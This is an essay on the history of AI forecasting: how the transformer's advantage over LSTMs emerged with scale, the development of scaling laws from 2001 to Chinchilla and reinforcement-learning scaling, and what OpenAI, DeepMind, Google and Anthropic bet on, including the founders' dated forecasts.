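NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published three anonymous reviews of the transformer paper, all positive, in *Attention is All you Need* (2017). One reviewer called the paper "a clear accept" and expected it to affect language processing "almost instantly". Many people were already trying to reproduce the results, and this reviewer had spent a long time rebuilding the system from the code. The same reviewer thought that no single technique was strikingly new and that the achievement was getting the combination to work as well as LSTMs. Another reviewer called the architecture "entirely novel".

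The reviewers' reservations were about details. The one who rebuilt the system found that simple gradient descent worked for an LSTM but seemed to fail on the transformer, and that the schedule for changing the step size mattered a great deal. Another wanted a separate test on long sentences, because the paper argued, without testing it, that short paths between words should help there. None of the NIPS reviewers discussed what might happen if someone trained a much larger transformer on unlabelled text. They were judging a paper about translation, so their silence is only weak evidence of what they expected.

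Vaswani and colleagues stated plans for the transformer that went beyond translation but were still modest. They wrote that they were "excited about the future of attention-based models" and meant to try them on images, audio and video. They also wanted to restrict attention to nearby words in very long texts and to generate output less sequentially. Transformers did spread to images, audio and video, but most language models still generate one token at a time. "Attention Is All You Need" reported that bigger models did better, as expected, but its biggest had 213 million weights, and it did not discuss models a thousand times that size.

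For most of the following year, the evidence was mixed. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, a method that trained an LSTM to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles and then adapted it to classify texts. It beat earlier methods on six tests. In February the Allen Institute for AI released ELMo, which used LSTMs trained to predict words in both directions. Adding it to existing systems set records on six different language tasks. Both results suggested that pre-training on ordinary text was the big advance, but they gave no reason to think that it required a transformer.

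In April 2018, Google researchers, including several of the transformer's inventors, published RNMT+, a recurrent translation system that challenged the transformer more directly. They trained it with many of the techniques that had come with the transformer, and it scored slightly higher than the transformer on the same German and French tests. So part of the transformer's lead in 2017 had come from better training methods. A hybrid that used a transformer to read the source sentence and a recurrent network to write the translation scored higher still. Since some of the transformer's own inventors were still finding uses for recurrence, outsiders had good reason to hesitate before predicting that transformers would replace recurrent networks.

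OpenAI released its first GPT model in June. Like ULMFiT, it learned to predict the next word and was then adapted to particular tasks, but it used a transformer, and it set records on nine of twelve tests. Its developers also ran the comparison that had been missing. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the rest of the method, the average score fell by 5.6 points. The comparison was not perfectly fair, because the LSTM had only one layer and the method was designed around a transformer, but the gap was large. Google's BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, followed in October and set records on eleven tasks.

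### Why small experiments hid the advantage

Translation was a poor test of what the transformer could do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, by how well they predicted the token at each position. The LSTMs matched the transformers on early tokens but stopped improving after fewer than 100, while the transformers kept improving as they had more text to draw on.

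Most sentences are much shorter than 100 tokens, so a system that translates one sentence at a time rarely reaches the length at which an LSTM falls behind. GNMT and RNMT+ also had attention between the source sentence and the translation, which compensated for the worst weakness of recurrence. The missing test on long sentences might not have changed this conclusion much, since Bahdanau's system could already handle 50 words. The LSTM's disadvantage became important when developers wanted a model to use whole pages of text.

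The transformer's advantage also grows with the amount of computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and compared the computation each needed to predict text equally well. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much as transformers to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2017 models gives a factor of about 77.

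The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as computation increases. Excluding the error that no model can remove, a tenfold increase in computation cuts the transformer's error by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. If the curves held at smaller budgets, they would meet at around 10¹³ operations, where an experimenter would see no reason to switch to the transformer. The exact crossing point is unreliable because the measurements start at 10¹⁶.

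These transformers included refinements made after 2017, but Gundlach and colleagues also tested a version without four of them, and its error fell almost as fast. The steeper improvement therefore came mostly from the original architecture, and in principle somebody could have measured it at the time. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The big transformer took a similar amount of training, three and a half days on eight slightly older chips.

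Few researchers in 2017 compared architectures in this way. They usually trained each design at one size and reported the best score, which does not show whether the gap will widen. Those who did make such comparisons might have drawn the wrong conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies, one from 2017, in which changing the architecture made little difference to how fast the error fell. But a 2021 study of speech found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

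The exact multiples are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap. The LSTM's training also passed corrections back through only 32 steps at a time, which may have worsened its results. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid much of the transformer's advantage in using distant words. Extending the trend also magnifies small errors. The central estimate is that all the improvements between the LSTM and the methods of 2023 together reduced the computation needed 3,360-fold. If the difference between the two architectures' rates of improvement were a quarter smaller or larger, that figure could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000.

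The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. The effect poses a general problem for forecasters because a new design may look only slightly better, or even slightly worse, in a small experiment and still perform much better at a hundred thousand times the scale. Outsiders who can afford only small experiments will tend to recognise such a design late.

### When an informed observer should have favoured the transformer

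In June 2017, an observer should have treated the transformer as the best new design for translation and a serious candidate for other language tasks. It needed much less computation, and it suited chips that were gaining power mainly by doing more calculations in parallel. Someone who already believed, as Moravec did, that progress would come from more computing power had an extra reason to favour it. But anyone confident that it would displace recurrent networks would have been right partly by luck. The evidence came from one kind of task, ConvS2S was also parallel and only slightly behind on translation into French, and RNMT+ would soon show that recurrent networks could still be improved.

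From June 2018, an informed observer should have thought it more likely than not that the leading language models of the next few years would be transformers. GPT, released that month, showed that the transformer worked outside translation, and its developers had compared it directly with an LSTM on the same tasks. After BERT appeared in October, an observer would have needed a special reason to expect anything else. Kaplan and colleagues explained the difference between transformers and LSTMs in January 2020, more than a year after the outcome had become foreseeable.

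OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Its architecture was therefore foreseeable with reasonable confidence about two years ahead, and as an outside possibility about three years ahead. In the summer of 2016, anyone could justifiably have said only that attention would become more important and that recurrence slowed training and might not be necessary.

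## Scaling laws and the people who expected them

GPT-3 used almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but had 117 times as many weights. OpenAI's researchers had good reason to expect an improvement, because some of them had measured how a language model's error falls as the model grows. A formula fitted to such measurements is called a scaling law. Other researchers had already found similar patterns in systems very different from transformers.

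### From more text to a power law

Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to improve its algorithm or give it more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tried more text first. They trained four simple learning programs to choose the right word from each of ten sets that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label the examples, because well-edited text already contains the right word. They increased the training text from one million words, a typical amount at the time, to one billion.

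Banko and Brill found that programs' accuracy at choosing between easily confused words rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training text, and was still rising at a billion words. One program's error rate fell from 3.8 to 1.2 per cent on "then" and "than", and from 18 to 10 per cent on "among" and "between". Letting several programs vote on the answer helped when text was scarce, but made the results worse on the largest collections. Banko and Brill concluded that the field should put more effort into building large collections of text and less into comparing algorithms on small ones.

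Choosing between confusable words is a narrow task. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for a general rule at the Chinese company Baidu. They took leading neural networks for four tasks and trained them on subsets of the data, roughly doubling the size each time until the largest was hundreds of times the smallest. For each subset they searched for the size of network that worked best. The experiments would have taken a single graphics processor about fifty years. In every task, the error followed a power law:

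error = a × D^(−b)

Here D is the amount of training data, and a and b are numbers that researchers have to measure. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the formula gives a straight line with a slope of −b. The exponent b makes an enormous difference to how much data an improvement requires:

| Task | Exponent b | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
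| Translation | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image recognition | 0.309 | about 9 times |

The figures in the last column depend on the line continuing, which it cannot do forever. Some error will always remain, because text is partly unpredictable and people mislabel some photographs. The law also fails with very little data. With fewer than about 25 photographs of each kind of object, the image networks did hardly better than guessing.

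Existing theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the exponents they measured were lower. They also found that a better architecture moved the line down without making it steeper. For example, two quite different recurrent networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues suggested that researchers could therefore compare architectures on small datasets and expect the best one to remain the best on larger datasets.

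Researchers who followed this advice would have undervalued the transformer, whose lead over the LSTM grew with computation in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the Baidu team varied data rather than computation and, for word prediction, tested only recurrent networks. But the team's rule about architectures applied much less generally than its finding that more data helps.

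### The formula for transformers

Kaplan and colleagues made similar measurements for transformers in January 2020. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and also varied the shape of the networks. Shape hardly mattered. A wide model with six layers had an error within 3 per cent of that of a narrower one with 48 layers. The amounts of data and computation and the number of weights mattered far more, and each followed a power law when the other two were not holding the model back. For computation, the formula is

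L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the average next-token error, −log p, over the test text. C is the computation in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The formula assumes that developers divide the computation optimally between model size and training data.

With one petaflop/s-day of computation, L is about 2.66. Ten times as much computation multiplies L by 10^(−0.05), reducing it by about 11 per cent to 2.37. The model's typical probability for the right token rises from 7 to 9 per cent. Another tenfold increase reduces L to 2.11. Halving L would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

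GPT-3 provided a test of the formula four months later, as it was more than a hundred times as large as any model in the study. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the formula gives an error of 1.76. A curve fitted to the GPT-3 models themselves gives about 1.73 for the same compute.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also advised on how to divide additional computation between model size and data, but their advice was wrong. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and trained several of the largest models up to 2022 on about 300 billion tokens each, even though the models differed greatly in size.

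Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, a model should therefore be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much data.

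The earlier mistake came partly from how Kaplan's team handled the step size in gradient descent, which developers usually reduce gradually during training. The team used the same schedule for every run and took some measurements partway through, before the step size had finished decreasing. This made short training runs look less effective than they could have been. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and the best balance between model size and training data seems to shift slightly as models grow.

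DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as training the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. Chinchilla also needed less computation to run.

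The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has a separate term for each source of error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The exact values are less certain than the paper implied. By one method, the exponent for model size was 0.46, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of only 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the paper's confidence intervals. The general advice to use more data has held up better. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, used about 40 tokens per weight, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Developers often exceed the ratio that is best for training because a smaller model costs less to run.

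The correction also removed a supposed limit. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas for data and computation contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformer language models might reach their best performance there. The contradiction arose because they expected data to grow so slowly. GPT-4 used roughly 230,000 petaflop/s-days and was much better than its predecessors.

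### Average error and particular abilities

A scaling law predicts average error over a large amount of text, which is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on some piece of reasoning, and learning it raises the probability a model gives the right token from 1 to 90 per cent. The error on each of those tokens falls by about 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0045, about 0.25 per cent of GPT-3's error and too little to notice on a graph. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning, comparing the smooth curve to economic growth, which can be measured without knowing which technologies are behind it.

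Chinchilla's error on a collection of Wikipedia articles was only about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's, but its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. On average, 73 forecasters surveyed in 2021 expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed 63.4 per cent more than a year early.

A developer cannot use a scaling law fitted to one architecture to predict how another will perform. A forecaster who knew only the LSTM's curve in 2017 would have correctly expected more computation to help, but would have underestimated how much.

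### The case for general methods

Two essays argued that these curves reflected something basic about AI. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviewed seventy years of research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, computation becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes the specialised one.

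The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features.

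Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is persuasive about the direction of progress, but its examples are all cases where more computation succeeded. The lesson is also hard to apply in advance. Convolution is a human idea about images, and Sutton accepts that modern vision networks still use it. Language models, which the essay never mentions, fit the lesson awkwardly. Their learning method is general, but they learn from human writing, and Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

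Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3, described a strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that works well at any size, they need only train larger networks on more varied data for more sophisticated behaviour to appear. Branwen attributed a weaker form to DeepMind, which expected that it would need large amounts of computation but would also have to invent a separate algorithm for each part of the brain.

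Branwen's main argument is that a model must learn progressively harder things to keep improving its predictions. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to keep track of who is alive in a story or predict that ice cream in a freezer will not melt. Each such improvement reduces the average only slightly, but it requires much of what people call intelligence. This extends Mahoney's argument about compression by describing the order in which the abilities might appear.

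Most researchers were unconvinced, and Branwen sets out several reasons for doubt:

- The argument may be true only in theory. AIXI also solves every problem if the computer is large enough.
- Learning to reason might take more text than exists.
- A model might spend its extra capacity on memorising facts instead of learning general rules.
- The architecture might have a flaw that stops progress at some size, however much data it receives.
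- Training GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million, and many researchers thought the money would do more good if spent on efficient methods.

These doubts were reasonable before GPT-3. Branwen had shared some of them and expected returns to start falling off by about 100 billion weights. The worry about architecture proved wrong over the range developers have tried since, but the worry about the supply of text became more serious. Branwen's scornful portrait of the critics does not represent their opinions fairly.

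The essay also gives generous credit to people who had expected scaling to work, listing Moravec and Legg among the few who foresaw the decade's progress. But Legg wrote in 2009 that computing power was no longer the issue, and Moravec's early plan did not involve neural networks. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's new abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, would appear at that size.

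Branwen reported that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, from 3.3 to 1.73, but this seems to mix two units. The 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), in which GPT-2's error is about 2.3. The error therefore fell by about a quarter, which makes the connection between average error and ability even harder to guess. Branwen also doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race between companies, but it soon did.

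### Scaling reinforcement learning

The returns from reinforcement learning follow a different curve from those of pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the question, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. They measured the share of attempts at unfamiliar problems that succeeded, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

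success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the computation needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 0.25 with a ceiling of 0.61 and B equal to 1. It reaches 0.43 when C equals M, 0.54 with four times as much computation and 0.57 with eight times as much. Part of the contrast with pre-training comes from the measure, since a success rate cannot exceed 1 and so has to level off.

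The curve was predictable once training had stabilized. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours, though this is a much shorter extrapolation than from Kaplan's models to GPT-3. The curve's ceiling also depended on the details of the method. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more, as voting had in 2001, so a developer needs to estimate each method's ceiling as well as how fast it improves at first.

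A model that improves at mathematics does not always improve at other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The trained models solved more mathematics problems than the originals with a single attempt at each, but often solved fewer with 1,024 attempts. This suggests that the training often makes a model choose the better of its existing strategies more reliably, but reduces variety.

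One exception was a planning task that one of the original models almost always failed, where training raised its success rate with 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also found that the reliability of scaling curves depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test, so a developer cannot assume that a curve measured in mathematics will hold for planning.

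### Are the returns from pre-training slowing?

The scaling law implies diminishing returns. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling of model size or data cuts the error by only a few per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. With Kaplan's exponent, that growth would reduce the error by about 7 per cent a year.

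In 2025 and 2026, people argued about whether such gains were still worth the cost. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling at OpenAI, told Patel that the "age of scaling" was giving way to a new age of research. The same month, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who had worked with Sutskever on the 2014 translation system, said that better pre-training had drastically improved Gemini 3 and that there were "no walls in sight".

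These statements are compatible, because better pre-training can come from better data and methods as well as from more computation. Google did not publish the figures needed to separate their effects. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is evidence that developers had found a more efficient way to improve certain abilities than scale alone. It was the company's largest model at the time, but smaller reasoning models did much better on mathematics tests. This does not contradict the scaling law, which concerns how well models predict text.

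The supply of text is a more basic problem. Epoch AI thought that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, such a run would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion would be available by then, including images, video and repeated use of the same data, so there might not be enough. It expected electricity to run short first, since the run would need about 6 gigawatts, more than 200 times as much as Llama 3.1's training. These estimates don't cover what such a run would achieve.

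Models could also write some of their own training data. Banko and Brill tried a simple version in 2001 by letting their programs label new text and keeping only the answers on which all ten agreed. The error rate in choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.8 to 2.9 per cent with 100 million words of new text, but rose to 4.1 per cent with 500 million. Modern methods are far better, especially where a computer can check the answers, but more data still doesn't make up for unreliable data.

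### A forecast about quantity

By December 2017, anyone who had read the Baidu paper could have made a useful forecast about language models. Its curve for predicting words implied that training on a thousand times as much text, with a suitably larger network, would cut the error by about 36 per cent. They did not need to know about the transformer, because much the same pattern had already appeared in the simple programs of 2001 and in several kinds of recurrent network.

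The forecast was more reliable about direction than about rates. Exponents differed between tasks, the transformer improved faster than the LSTM, and the best balance between model size and data changed within about two years of Kaplan's paper. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this was a forecast of "grind", so it could still hold when the architecture changed. It could have helped a laboratory decide how much data and how many chips to buy, but not choose which network to train or predict what the trained network would be able to do.

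## What laboratories bet on before the results were in

A laboratory that spends most of its computing budget on one project is forecasting that the project will work. Budgets and hiring plans are harder to revise afterwards than memories, but they can understate what people believed. In February 2026 Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, why it did not buy computing power more aggressively. Amodei replied that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, Fortune (2026) reported. In the same interview he gave a 90 per cent chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He was cautious because of the financial risk of misjudging when such systems would arrive, though he had little doubt that they would.

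### OpenAI's plans of 2016

In June 2016, six months after the laboratory's launch, OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals over the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk:

- a single measure of how well an agent achieves its user's goals in games, robotics and language tasks
- an ordinary shop-bought robot that does basic housework
- an agent that carries out complex tasks described in words, and asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous
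- one agent that can solve any game used in the measure

The third goal fairly describes a modern AI assistant, but the founders wrote that no promising algorithms existed for holding a conversation or following complex instructions. They expected to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms", and did not suggest training a network to predict text. OpenAI never produced the household robot, and by 2021 it had closed its first robotics team.

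OpenAI's next large project was Universe, a platform on which AI programs could learn to use a computer. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) describes a collection of more than a thousand games, along with desktop programs such as web browsers. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) explains that an agent looked at the raw pixels on the screen, chose a click or keystroke, received a reward if it had made progress, and repeated. Karpathy's premature web-page agent was part of this project. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had hoped it would lead to agents that could do a job such as accounting. OpenAI abandoned Universe in 2018.

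### The founders' emails

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The dispute made public many of the founders' emails, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects. The emails are unusually good evidence because the founders wrote them without knowing what would happen, but people trying to win a case chose which ones to release. For example, OpenAI (2024) published some to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and early statements that AI would need billions of dollars support that argument.

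In February 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought large computer clusters were well worth having but less important than ideas, and he could not tell whether existing computers were too slow.

Sixteen months later he had changed his mind. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, laboratories could use a large cluster only to run many small experiments at once, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors, so they could make it a hundred times bigger without it taking longer.

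In July Sutskever added that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training takes longer, he argued, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time they use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware would therefore determine which discoveries are within reach. He wanted to expand OpenAI's supply of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, at a cost of at most $12 million, and thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, already had about 100,000 graphics processors.

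These emails show a clear belief in scale two and a half years before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, but no such foresight about architecture. Google's researchers posted the transformer paper online on the same day as Sutskever's June update, in which he called self-play "a key path to AGI". In self-play, agents compete with one another, so they always face opponents of about their own ability and have to keep improving. The update's only item on language was an attempt to get such agents to invent their own.

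Sutskever's emails of June and July 2017 also contain dated forecasts:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's program masters one-on-one Dota 2, a video game, in a month | Took two months |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube or does one of two similar tricks within six months | Nearly two years late |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) by the end of August | Wrong |
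| Deep-learning hardware gets ten times faster each year for four to five years | Wrong: Nvidia's best chip of 2022 was about eight times as fast as its best of 2017 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" by mid-2020 | Wrong |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem by mid-2020 | Five or six years late |
| AI consistently wins programming contests by mid-2020 | About five years late |
| Convincing chatbots exist by mid-2020, but none passes the Turing test | Roughly right |

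Most of the results he predicted came later than he expected or have not come. He was much better at choosing which quantity to increase than at predicting what would follow and when. The hardware forecast is an especially weak part of his record, because he expected faster chips to provide most of the extra computing power, but laboratories got it largely by buying more chips and spending far more money.

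In January 2018, seven months after the transformer was published, OpenAI's leaders still expected to reach AGI through games. Brockman told Musk that the laboratory had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)", which he thought AlphaGo and Dota had validated. He named two major demonstrations and eight other breakthroughs of the previous five years. The eight included the translation system that Sutskever had built at Google with recurrent networks, but not the transformer.

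Karpathy, by then at Musk's car company Tesla, wrote on the same day that computing power would be necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since about the 1990s. This view has held up well, unlike his advice that OpenAI join Tesla, which he gave because he could see no other way for it to reach Google's level of funding within a decade. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI eighteen months later and, according to press reports, another $10 billion in 2023.

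### How OpenAI came to bet on GPT

OpenAI's use of computing power confirms that language was at first a minor project. In June 2018 it announced GPT and a team of five programs that played the full version of Dota. By OpenAI's figures, GPT had trained for a month on eight graphics processors, while the Dota programs used 256, along with 128,000 ordinary processor cores. By the time the Dota project ended in 2019, its main training run had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with about one for GPT.

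As late as December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Altman's update to Musk covered a Dota tournament and a robot hand before it turned to language. Altman hoped that OpenAI's models could write short stories and carry on a good dialogue within a year. GPT-2 could write something like a short story. GPT-3 then used almost five times as much computation as the main Dota run. OpenAI had moved its largest bet to language after seeing the first language results, but before those results convinced most rivals.

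The games still mattered to this decision. According to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press story about the trial, Sutskever told the jury that after the 2017 Dota victory the founders realised they would need "a big computer" to make progress. They began discussing a for-profit company to pay for it. They had learned something true about scale from the project, although they were wrong about where self-play would lead. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at his company were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims while it was deciding whether to invest.

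Musk was also sceptical. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at zero, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. GPT-3 made it relevant within eighteen months, though Microsoft's money was arguably a dramatic change in resources. Musk had also said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately. That was too pessimistic for GPT-3, which cost perhaps $5 million to train.

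### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei was at OpenAI during these years, and Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people credit him with pioneering the GPT-3 project. He says that he wrote an internal document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever new methods matter little and that only a few things matter a great deal. He listed them in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026):

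1. the amount of raw computation
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep improving the model at any scale, such as predicting text or earning a reward
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that computation flows smoothly

This list does not name an architecture. The last two factors rule out designs that become unstable as they grow, but they do not favour a transformer over a stable recurrent network. Amodei says the document was not specifically about language models. At the time he was also thinking of robotics and of the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo and the Dota programs. Someone who accepted every item on the list could still have invested only in game-playing systems.

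People outside OpenAI know of the document mainly from Amodei's later accounts, and its date is uncertain. He places it in 2017 but also says the first GPT "had just come out", which would mean the summer of 2018. Either date is earlier than Sutton's 2019 essay, which Amodei thinks presents basically the same hypothesis. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he does not think Amodei has rewritten history.

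The exact wording would matter most for the third factor, the breadth of the data. Amodei recalls that GPT, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 did better because it learned from a wide range of web pages. Amodei predicted this result only if he had already written in 2017 that data must be broad. Nobody can tell from an interview whether he had, because he may have learned this from the result and added the point later, or he may remember the original as clearer than it was.

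Amodei was also less certain than the word "hypothesis" might suggest in hindsight. He says that when he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, he gave it about a 50 per cent chance of continuing to work, which he thought was much higher than most people's estimates. In 2023 he told Patel that nobody yet knew why scaling works and that the evidence for it was almost entirely empirical. His success, like part of Moravec's, came from taking a trend seriously without claiming to have a theory that explained it.

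### DeepMind, Google Brain and Anthropic

DeepMind's early strategy, like Legg's 2009 forecast, combined ideas from the brain with reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, had a doctorate in neuroscience. Gwern Branwen wrote in 2020 that DeepMind was willing to spend heavily on a method that had already been shown to scale, as it did with AlphaGo, but not to stake the company on one simple method.

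DeepMind was well funded. Karpathy estimated its 2016 operating costs at about $250 million, excluding computers. Its strategy also produced AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize. But it was slower than OpenAI to build a large language model. Its researchers had trained one, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. They could hardly have done this so quickly without already having the skills and equipment, so they had probably expected less from large language models.

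Google Brain is a harder case, because some of its researchers did expect large language models to be important. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had helped build a recurrent language model with 137 billion weights before the transformer existed, though only a small part of the network processed each word. In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, but did not release it to the public, citing concerns about safety and bias. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Shazeer had circulated a memo called "Meena Eats the World", in which he predicted that the chatbot could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. He left in 2021 to start a chatbot company, Character.AI.

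If that report is accurate, somebody at Google wrote down an excellent forecast but could not persuade the company to act on it. A company's choices are therefore an unreliable guide to what its best-informed employees believed. Google also had more to lose than OpenAI, since a chatbot that invented facts could damage its very profitable search business, so its reluctance to release Meena is weak evidence of how capable it expected language models to become. Its slowness to train a bigger model is better evidence. Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion weights, in April 2022, almost two years after GPT-3.

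Anthropic began in 2021, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. NDTV attributes the split to differences over vision and approach, and says Amodei believed that scaling greatly improved AI models. Several founders had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws and could already see that a large transformer worked, so founding the company required little foresight about architecture. They were betting that the returns from scaling would continue and that a new company could raise enough money to pursue them.

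Amodei correctly predicted that spending would rise but probably overestimated how fast. In 2023 he told the investment firm a16z that the most expensive models cost about $100 million. He expected several developers to have models costing about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. Developers rarely publish such costs, but most outside estimates for models released in 2024 were below $200 million.

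### Insight or luck?

Some laboratory was likely to look prescient whatever happened. Suppose that ten laboratories each choose one of five research directions at random, and that only one direction works. Each laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, so the chance that at least one chooses correctly is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or about 89 per cent. On average two laboratories will succeed without any insight, and journalists will ask their founders how they knew. Real laboratories copy one another, which lowers the chance that anyone finds the right direction. If all ten followed the same fashion, it would be only 20 per cent. But they also hedge. A laboratory that backs three of the five directions has a 60 per cent chance of including the winner, and OpenAI was working on robots, games and language from the start.

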